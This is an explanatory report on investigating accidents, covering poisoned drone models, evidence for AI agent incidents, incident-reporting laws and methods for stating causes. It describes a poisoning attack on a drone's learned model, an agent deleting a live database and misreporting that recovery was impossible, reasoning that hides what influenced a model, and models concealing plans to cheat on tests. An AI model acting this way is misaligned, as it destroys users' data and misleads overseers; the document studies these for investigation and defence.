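When a drone keeps learning during a mission, a crash can destroy the only current copy of its model, leaving the operator with the version from before takeoff. An attacker can also poison the model. For example, they could put a distinctive marking on obstacles in places where the drone's distance sensor reports a clear path, so that the drone learns to treat the marking as a sign of safety.

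*FIRA*, a study by Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, proposes sending the most useful parts of a drone's changing model to the ground by radio. Before the flight, the software maps how the drone's modules exchange data and ranks groups of artificial neurons by their influence on the model's output. During the flight, it sends telemetry and the highest-ranked groups, as few as 70 out of 960 on a slow link. After a crash, it looks for the first abnormal motor behaviour and traces the messages backwards to see whether the learned model was involved. It then updates the copy of the model on the ground with the values received and tests it for poisoning.

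The method identified the right cause in 46 of 48 simulated crashes, but a poisoned model caused all 48, so a program that always gave that answer would have been right every time. The study therefore shows that the method rarely misses a poisoned model, but not how often it would wrongly identify a healthy one as the cause after, say, a battery failure. The team did find that models behaved differently before and after poisoning, which is encouraging, but it did not test the whole method on crashes with other causes.

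The ground copy is also too incomplete to replay the drone's decision faithfully. In the tests where the drone lost its target, the attacker's marking fooled the complete poisoned model 96 per cent of the time, but the partial copies only 11 to 19 per cent of the time. Investigators could use such a copy to detect tampering, but if they ran the drone's last images through it, they would usually get a different result from the one that caused the crash. Sending more data doesn't always help. In one of the two failures, the method missed the poisoning at 0.2 megabits per second, although it had worked at 0.1, because the additional neurons were mostly undamaged and hid the damaged ones.

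### What investigators need from an AI agent

An AI agent uses a language model to act through software tools, such as a browser, an email account or a database. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, identify three kinds of information that investigators need:

- Activity logs contain everything that went into and came out of the model and the agent's other parts, including the user's request, the web pages it read and any reasoning it wrote out.
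- System documentation and access cover the exact version, its settings and its history of changes. In serious cases, investigators may also need to run the model themselves.
- Tool information covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, what it returned, any errors and the state it was in.

Suppose a company has a live database called "orders" and a disposable copy called "orders_test". An employee asks an agent to delete the copy, and seven minutes later the live database is gone. The server's log identifies the agent's account as the one that deleted it. Each missing record would leave investigators with a different uncertainty:

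| Missing record | Explanations that remain possible |
|---|---|
| The employee's request | The employee named the wrong database, or the agent chose it |
| The files and web pages the agent read | Something in them misled the model, or it made the mistake without any prompting |
| The model's exact output | The model wrote the wrong name, or the code that passes its commands to the tool cut off "_test" |
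| The tool's settings and replies | The command was wrong, or the tool had linked the name "orders_test" to the live database |
| The version and change history | The weakness had existed for months, or an update that morning introduced it |

With all these records, investigators might find that the request was correct but the model wrote the wrong name. They might also find that the agent had just opened an old setup file, which wrongly stated that "orders_test" was now called "orders". The file then looks like the explanation, and they can test it on a copy of the system. Suppose the agent deletes the wrong database in 30 of 100 runs with the file and in 2 of 100 without it:

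share of deletions due to the file = (30 − 2) ÷ 30 = 93 per cent

This can't prove that the file caused the original deletion, but it suggests that the file very likely contributed. Investigators would still have to find out why the agent had permission to delete the live database.

Pustozerova and colleagues, who focus on attacks, would also record what the agent reads from and writes to its long-term memory, and on whose authority it acts. They distinguish the freedom an agent has by design from the freedom it has in practice. For example, an agent might be designed to need an employee's approval for every deletion, but the employee might click "approve" without reading the request.

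### Why a model's explanation is testimony

An agent's explanation of why it deleted a database may suggest something to check, but investigators should treat it like a witness's testimony. Unlike a command log, which separate code records as each command happens, the explanation is generated afterward. A language model produces it like any other text, by continuing the conversation plausibly, and normally has no record of the calculations behind its earlier output. The wording of the question can also shape the answer, so a model asked why it panicked may well describe panicking.

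In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. According to the agent's messages, nobody could undo the deletion, but the customer then restored the data with the ordinary rollback function.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This record is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, but it can leave out what influenced the model. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. In cases where the model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, so investigators would need to repeat the test on the version involved in the incident.

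Training can make written reasoning less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite research at OpenAI in which an agent wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat on a test. The OpenAI researchers also found that penalising such reasoning can lead models to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

An explanation in the agent's written reasoning is therefore a hypothesis. If the reasoning mentions the setup file, the activity log should show that the agent opened it, and the agent should make the wrong deletion less often when rerun without the file.

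### Duties to keep logs and report incidents

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these records for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants. The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, recent amendments postponed the logging duties, but the duty to report serious incidents took effect in August 2026.

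| Rule | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and organisations using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers must report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |
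| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents | 1 January 2026 |

For now, a provider may have to report an incident without having been required to keep the logs that would explain it. The postponed chapter also contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so it may be unclear which ones the reporting duty covers before 2027.

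*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the reporting deadlines under Article 73. A provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents, including serious harm to health, property or the environment and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

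While a provider is investigating, Article 73 also bars it from altering the system in a way that could affect later findings on the cause until it has informed the authorities. The rule is sensible for software that a company can change for every user within minutes. The provider has to notify the authorities but doesn't need their permission, so the rule need not delay an urgent repair for long. A provider could notify them and switch off a dangerous function on the same day.

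SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents it covers involve actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York has adopted the same definition of an incident.

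The deleted "orders" database would probably not trigger either law, because an ordinary office agent isn't usually a high-risk system and losing the company's orders injured nobody. Whether the logs survive would depend mostly on contracts and company policy. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage, and Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. A customer who asked for the logs after five weeks might have been too late.

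Even six months can be too short a time to keep logs. If an attacker plants a false note in an agent's memory in January and the agent acts on it in August, the record of who planted it may be gone. Pustozerova and colleagues add that the AI Act's logging articles don't specifically require companies to record tool commands, changes to memory or the delegation of tasks.

### Privacy and fuller logs

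A full activity log contains everything people typed and the agent read, which could include medical details, passwords and emails from people who never used the agent. European data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. Even with names removed, someone may be able to identify people from the remaining details, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. A large store of logs is also worth stealing. Pustozerova and colleagues describe how an attacker could cause an incident so that the compulsory report exposes a company's secrets.

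These are good reasons not to keep everything for years, and a company can delete its logs on a fixed date. But as with crash data from cars, they justify limiting who can see the logs more than recording less in them. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, which can be extended if an investigation needs more time. They also recommend keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions.

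Companies could also keep different parts of the log for different periods. The time of a command, the tool's name and the model version usually reveal little about anyone, so a company could store them for years and delete the full text after a month or two unless someone reports a problem. In the "orders" example, investigators who arrived after the deletion would still know that the agent had opened the setup file, but not what was in it. If the company had also stored the file's hash, investigators could check whether a surviving copy was identical to the one the agent had read.

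## From the sequence of events to a stated cause

Even with a complete log and an accurate replay, investigators have to decide which of the many things that preceded an accident to report as its causes. Suppose a train driver arrives ten minutes late for work, the train leaves ten minutes late, and it hits a bus at a level crossing. If the driver had been on time, the train and the bus would have missed each other, but improving drivers' punctuality would not make level crossings safer. The example comes from *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008), a guide to how the Australian Transport Safety Bureau chooses and tests explanations.

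### The Australian method

The bureau looks for safety factors, which are events or conditions that increase risk. A late departure doesn't normally increase risk, so investigators exclude it at once. To list possible factors, they start with technical failures and what individuals did. They then look at local conditions such as fatigue or glare, at controls such as training and procedures, and at how the organisation managed those controls. They put each possible factor through up to three tests.

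| Test | Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Did the event happen, or was the condition present? | Investigators test its influence |
| Influence | Without it, would the accident, some of the harm or another contributing factor probably not have occurred? | It is a contributing factor |
| Importance | If they can't show that it had an influence, does it still matter for future safety? | It goes in the report as another safety factor |

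For existence and influence, investigators fill in an evidence table. For each piece of evidence, they list its strengths and weaknesses and whether it supports the finding, opposes it, has no effect or leaves them unsure. They have to include contrary evidence, and they treat the finding as unproven until they have enough support for it. They also consider what evidence they would expect if the finding were true but have not found.

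In this method, "probably" means a likelihood of more than 66 per cent. The bureau took its scale from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change because research shows that people interpret such words very differently and underestimate how much others' interpretations vary.

| Wording | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% |
| Very likely | Over 90% |
| Likely, or probable | Over 66% |
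| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% |

The numbers are judgements, and the bureau treats the boundaries between terms as approximate. It left "possible" off the scale because the word can mean any probability above zero. It also left out "the most likely explanation", which only ranks explanations. If three explanations have probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, the leading one is probably wrong. The British inquiry into the Tornado shot down by a Patriot battery called a power failure the most likely reason for the silent transponder, so readers can't tell from that wording how confident the inquiry was.

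### A drone crash with ten seconds missing

Suppose a delivery drone is flying level at 120 metres when its log stops. A street camera shows it hitting the road ten seconds later. One possible factor is that the battery's voltage fell too low to run the flight computer, which needs at least 18 volts. The evidence table for its existence might look like this:

| Evidence | Strengths and weaknesses | Effect |
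|---|---|---|
| The voltage fell from 21.5 to 18.2 in the last 20 logged seconds | The sensor was accurate when investigators tested it | Supports |
| Every channel of the log stopped at the same moment | A faulty storage device could also do this | Supports |
| On the video, the drone's lights went out as the log ended | The lights share the computer's power supply but don't depend on the storage device | Supports |
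| The battery supplied 21 volts after the crash | A weak battery often recovers once nothing is drawing current | No effect |
| The camera's microphone picked up the motors for two more seconds | The motors should stop without the computer | Opposes |

The last item could disprove the finding, so the investigators cut the power to the computer of an identical drone. Its motors, which draw power directly from the battery, keep following their last command for two seconds and then stop. That explains the sound, and the investigators conclude that the computer very likely lost power because of low voltage.

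To test influence, they have to ask whether the drone would have crashed anyway. The log can't help with the last ten seconds, but its final height can. In drop tests, an unpowered drone of this type reaches a steady speed of about 18 metres a second, which means it takes about eight seconds to fall 120 metres. Adding the two seconds for which the motors kept turning gives:

2 + 8 = 10 seconds

A controlled emergency descent at 5 metres a second would have taken 24 seconds. A broken propeller could have caused a similar fall, but the last motor readings were normal, and the investigators found every propeller at the site, with damage typical of hitting a road. They therefore concluded that the power loss probably caused the crash.

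The investigators still don't know whether the computer restarted on the way down. Nothing suggests that it did, but the bureau forbids using low-probability words such as "unlikely" when the evidence is lacking. The report should say that there was not enough evidence to tell.

The investigators also find that the remote operator was supervising twelve drones, although the company's limit was ten. This condition existed, but it fails the test for influence because nobody could have sent commands to a drone whose computer had no power. It still passes the test for importance, because in a slower emergency an overloaded operator might miss the chance to intervene. If investigators reported only what contributed to this crash, the company might never hear about the problem.

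### Whether two-thirds is enough

The low voltage now needs an explanation of its own. Suppose the investigators find that a worn battery probably caused it, and that the company probably kept the battery in use because it replaced batteries by age instead of by number of flights. Under the bureau's method, the replacement rule is a contributing factor because it probably led to another contributing factor. Its connection to the crash itself is weaker. If the investigators put the three links at 75, 80 and 90 per cent, and each estimate assumes that the other links hold, the chance that the whole chain is right is:

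0.75 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 54 per cent

The bureau accepts this weakening because it wants to find correctable problems, even those far removed from the accident. Before it adopted the method, its investigators listed a factor only if they were nearly certain that the accident depended on it. In practice, they listed mostly technical faults and pilots' actions, and seldom the organisation behind them.

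Australia's aviation regulator objected after the bureau used the new method on a 2005 crash near Lockhart River in Queensland. It thought 66 per cent was too low a threshold for relying on the findings. It also doubted that the public would notice the difference between a contributing factor and blame, particularly in a radio report lasting a few seconds. The coroner who examined the same crash praised the bureau's investigation but argued that nobody can measure the influence of human behaviour precisely enough to apply a percentage. He also pointed out that, under the Briginshaw principle, Australian courts expect stronger evidence for more serious findings.

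The bureau only partly applies that principle, and for most findings it has good reasons. If investigators are right about two-thirds of the time, a company that changes its battery rule on their advice will sometimes waste a little money. But wrongly finding that a named person deliberately destroyed an aircraft would do enormous harm, even in a report that assigns no blame, so using the same threshold for both kinds of finding seems hard to defend.

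### Air India 171

Investigators in India face a decision of this kind. On 12 June 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 bound for London crashed into a medical college hostel less than a minute after taking off from Ahmedabad. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground.

India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its preliminary report a month later, on 12 July. About three seconds after takeoff, the two engine fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff", roughly a second apart. On the cockpit voice recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. Both switches went back to "run" within about 14 seconds and the engines began to restart, but the aircraft was too low to recover.

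The sequence of events was therefore public after 30 days, but the bureau had not established why the switches moved. It paraphrased the pilots' exchange without identifying the speakers, so readers couldn't know the exact words or judge the tone.

A pilot has to lift each of these switches over a stop before moving it, which makes accidental movement harder. In 2018 the U.S. regulator warned airlines that some Boeing 737s had switches with this locking feature disengaged, and that the 787 used a similar design. It recommended but did not require an inspection, which Air India had not carried out.

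| Explanation | What fits | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot moved the switches deliberately | One second is enough to move them one after the other | Why anyone would do it, since the published facts contain no evidence of intent |
| A pilot moved them by mistake | Pilots use the same switches to shut down the engines after every flight | Why this happened during takeoff, when no procedure involves them |
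| Something knocked them | The 2018 warning described locks that did not engage | How it moved both switches, if their locks were sound |
| An electrical fault produced false signals | A flight data recorder stores signals and cannot see a hand | How it affected both engines, about a second apart |

The denial does little to distinguish between these explanations, because a pilot could honestly deny moving the switches if they had been knocked, if a fault had produced the signals, or if he had moved them without realising. He could also have been lying.

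A year later, IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) reported a government statement of 29 July that investigators had found no abnormality in the switches' locking mechanism. This counts against the switches having been knocked by accident, but the headline is broader than the statement, which was about the locks. Investigators were still examining the thrust control module, the unit that contains the switches.

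The investigators had also prepared a transcript of the voice recording and carried out a psychological autopsy, according to a court filing described in CNA's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026). A psychological autopsy tries to reconstruct a dead person's state of mind from records and interviews. The filing didn't identify the person. Such a review can reveal a crisis that colleagues had not noticed, but many people have troubles and harm nobody. Circular reasoning is also an easy mistake, and the ATSB guidelines warn against it. Investigators can't use the switch movement as their only evidence of a pilot's state of mind and then use that state of mind as their only evidence that he moved the switches.

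### What investigators, pilots and families want

The Indian government says its accident bureau is the proper authority and opposes a parallel inquiry. The bureau told the Supreme Court that there is an "absolute statutory prohibition" on giving cockpit recordings to an outside committee or the public, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026). The government also said investigators had completed four simulation tests that one of the petitioners had requested. On the first anniversary of the crash, officials urged the media and the public not to speculate, according to IANS's *Ahmedabad Plane Crash* (2026).

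Within days of the preliminary report, The Wall Street Journal reported that American officials' early assessment pointed towards the captain, Sumeet Sabharwal. The head of the NTSB called such reports premature and speculative.

Sabharwal's father and the Federation of Indian Pilots want an independent committee led by a retired Supreme Court judge. The Safety Matters Foundation has filed a separate petition for an independent inquiry. Roy reports in *Air India crash probe nearing completion* that the petitioners argue the preliminary report concentrated on the pilots without conclusive evidence. Jain (2026) reports in *Air India Crash* that the federation also wants investigators to consider an American firm's findings, and that the court asked the government to let the federation submit such material.

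Passengers' families don't all take the same position. In September 2025, relatives of four passengers sued Boeing and Honeywell, which made the switches, in an American court, arguing that the companies knew the locks could disengage and did too little about it. These relatives have a financial interest in a mechanical explanation, the pilots' federation has an interest in defending its profession, and the manufacturers have an interest in blaming the crew, but these interests don't show that any of them is wrong.

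The petitioners' case for access is stronger than their case for a second investigation. A new committee would have the same recordings and wreckage, and a judge has no special skill in interpreting either. But because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot check a finding that might depend heavily on a few spoken words. Including a full transcript of the relevant half-minute in the final report would largely meet that concern. Annex 13 already allows investigators to publish the parts of a transcript essential to understanding the accident.

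The bureau expected to finish a draft in the first week of October 2026. On 18 November, the government's lawyer, Tushar Mehta, told the Supreme Court that the investigation was in its last stage. Hindustan Times' *Air India crash probe at ‘fag end’, Centre tells Supreme Court* (2026) quotes him as saying that the court "may have it after two or three weeks", which sounds like a date for the report. Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026) describes two to three weeks as the length of the adjournment he requested. As of 6 December, almost 18 months after the crash, no final report had appeared. Other countries may take 60 days to comment on a draft, so even one finished on time in October could have been under review in early December.

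If the evidence shows that a pilot moved the switches, investigators can say so without claiming to know why. The NTSB did this in its 2002 report on EgyptAir flight 990, which crashed off Massachusetts in 1999. It attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs but said it had not determined why he made them. Egypt's authorities disagreed and argued that a mechanical failure was the cause.

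### The dispute over "cause"

People often describe an accident as a chain of events in which removing any link would have prevented the outcome. American law requires the NTSB to determine the "cause or probable cause" of each accident it investigates, so the board usually has to choose which links to name as causes.

For the Uber crash in Tempe, the board's statement of probable cause began with the distracted operator's failure to watch the road. It then listed contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's weak oversight. The board described the software's repeated loss of the pedestrian's earlier positions in detail elsewhere but left it out of the statement. An engineer who read only the statement could miss this flaw, which is the most useful lesson for building such cars.

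Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that choosing one event in the chain as the cause is arbitrary. Investigators can always go back another step, and they tend to stop for reasons unrelated to the accident, such as running out of information, reaching a familiar kind of mistake, or finding a politically acceptable explanation. She also objects to explaining accidents as chains of events, because an accident can happen when every component works as its designers intended. In Tempe, for example, the system reported no faults.

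Leveson proposes treating safety as a problem of control. Engineers, managers and regulators all place limits on what a system may do, and investigators should ask why those limits failed and why each person's decisions seemed reasonable at the time. In the Tempe case, this approach would lead investigators from the operator's phone to the company's belief that one person could watch an automated car for hours without losing attention. But almost anything can count as inadequate control, so an analysis can grow until nobody knows what to do first.

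Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, argues that people construct causes after the event instead of discovering them. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined the assumptions about how accidents happen in eight Swedish investigation manuals. They summed up the effect of such assumptions as "what you look for is what you find". Investigators will probably find whichever kind of cause their form is designed to record, such as human errors or failed barriers.

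This is a good reason to distrust the list of categories in any one manual, but it doesn't make all accounts equally good. The wire on the Yokohama train had broken regardless of which manual the investigators used. Method affects which facts investigators collect, and how far back they look, more than it affects whether those facts are true.

Defenders of naming a cause reply that a safety board exists to prevent the next accident, so it has to identify something that someone can change. Gravity is a necessary condition of every air crash, but no one can change it. On this view, it is sensible rather than arbitrary to stop tracing causes at one that can be remedied. Lawyers make a similar choice for a different purpose when they look for the person responsible. This would explain how a court and a safety board can name different causes for the same accident without either being wrong about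 the facts.

Identifying causes by what can be changed works for a list of causes but not for a single one, since most serious accidents offer several things to change. It can also favour the cheapest change, such as retraining an operator, over an expensive redesign. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau avoids part of this problem by not normally using the word "cause" in its findings and not ranking contributing factors, though it does rank safety problems by the risk they pose in future. In 1983, an Australian tribunal criticised the bureau's predecessor for naming a pilot's action as the only cause of an accident. ICAO's current rules let countries report causes, contributing factors or both.

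A long unranked list has a drawback too, because a company that receives 20 findings may fix the three easiest and say it has acted on the report. Ranking the remaining risks seems the best answer, because it shows people where to start without implying that the top item was most to blame.

### When investigators disagree about the same accident

If causes depend partly on the investigator, two teams could reach different conclusions even with the same technique. Anastacio Pinto Goncalves Filho, Gyuchan Thomas Jun and Patrick Waterson tested this in *Four Studies, Two Methods, One Accident* (2019) by comparing four published analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol, which killed 304 people in April 2014. Two teams had used AcciMap, a chart that links the decisions of governments, companies and crews to the accident, and two had used STAMP, Leveson's method.

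Even teams that had used the same technique produced different analyses and identified different factors. This is a reason not to treat a completed chart as an objective result. But the teams had worked separately, with different aims and sources, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the technique, the analysts or the evidence. To separate these, researchers would need to give many investigators the same file and the same amount of time.

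The official inquiry into the Sewol's wreck came closer to those conditions, because its members shared the evidence. In August 2018 they published two conclusions. Three members blamed the ship's poor stability and a fault in its steering, while the other three would not rule out an outside force, such as a collision. Publishing both frustrated the families but was more honest than a compromise that neither group believed.

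Investigators can also disagree because they apply different standards of reasoning. A small Whyalla Airlines aircraft crashed off South Australia in 2000 after both of its engines failed. The ATSB concluded that one engine's failure had led to the other's, partly because two independent failures on one flight would be so unlikely. In 2003 the state coroner decided that the failures were independent, and said the ATSB should have dismissed that explanation on scientific grounds instead of statistical ones.

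The coroner was wrong to treat statistics as unscientific, since a rare coincidence needs stronger evidence than a common event. He had a better point if he meant that rarity alone can't establish the cause. Any cause of a double engine failure is rare, so investigators have to compare the explanations with each other and with the marks on the metal. The bureau replied that its early draft had described independent failures, and that it changed its mind when new evidence arrived. That change is good evidence that it didn't start with a conclusion and work backwards.

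### Signs of a weak finding

Readers without technical knowledge can often spot a weak finding by checking whether the report lists the explanations that investigators rejected. If it mentions only one possible cause, the investigators may have had overwhelming evidence, or they may never have looked for an alternative. General Atomics, for example, attributed its YFQ-42A crash to an autopilot miscalculation without telling the public what else it had considered. A strong report gives each serious alternative and the evidence against it, as the Japanese board did when it explained why a driverless train had run backwards.

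Another warning sign is a claim that something did not happen because nobody recorded it. As in the search for Air France 447, finding nothing is weak evidence if the search could easily have missed its target. Suppose investigators thought there was a 20 per cent chance that a connector was loose before the crash, and the wreck is so badly burned that their examination would reveal a loose connector only half the time. After they find nothing, the chance is:

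(0.20 × 0.5) ÷ (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80) = 11 per cent

The examination has roughly halved the probability that the connector was loose, but writing "the connector was not loose" in the report would treat that probability as zero. When the log is missing, as it is for the last ten seconds of the drone's flight, the lack of a recorded fault is not evidence for or against a fault.

Stating every finding with the same confidence is also a bad sign. Investigators usually know the last few seconds of an accident better than they know why a manager made a decision two years earlier. If both appear as flat statements, readers can't tell which to rely on, and a company may spend heavily acting on the weaker finding. Britain's rail investigators avoided this on the Cambrian line by explaining how the speed limits had gone missing while admitting that they could not be certain which software fault was responsible.
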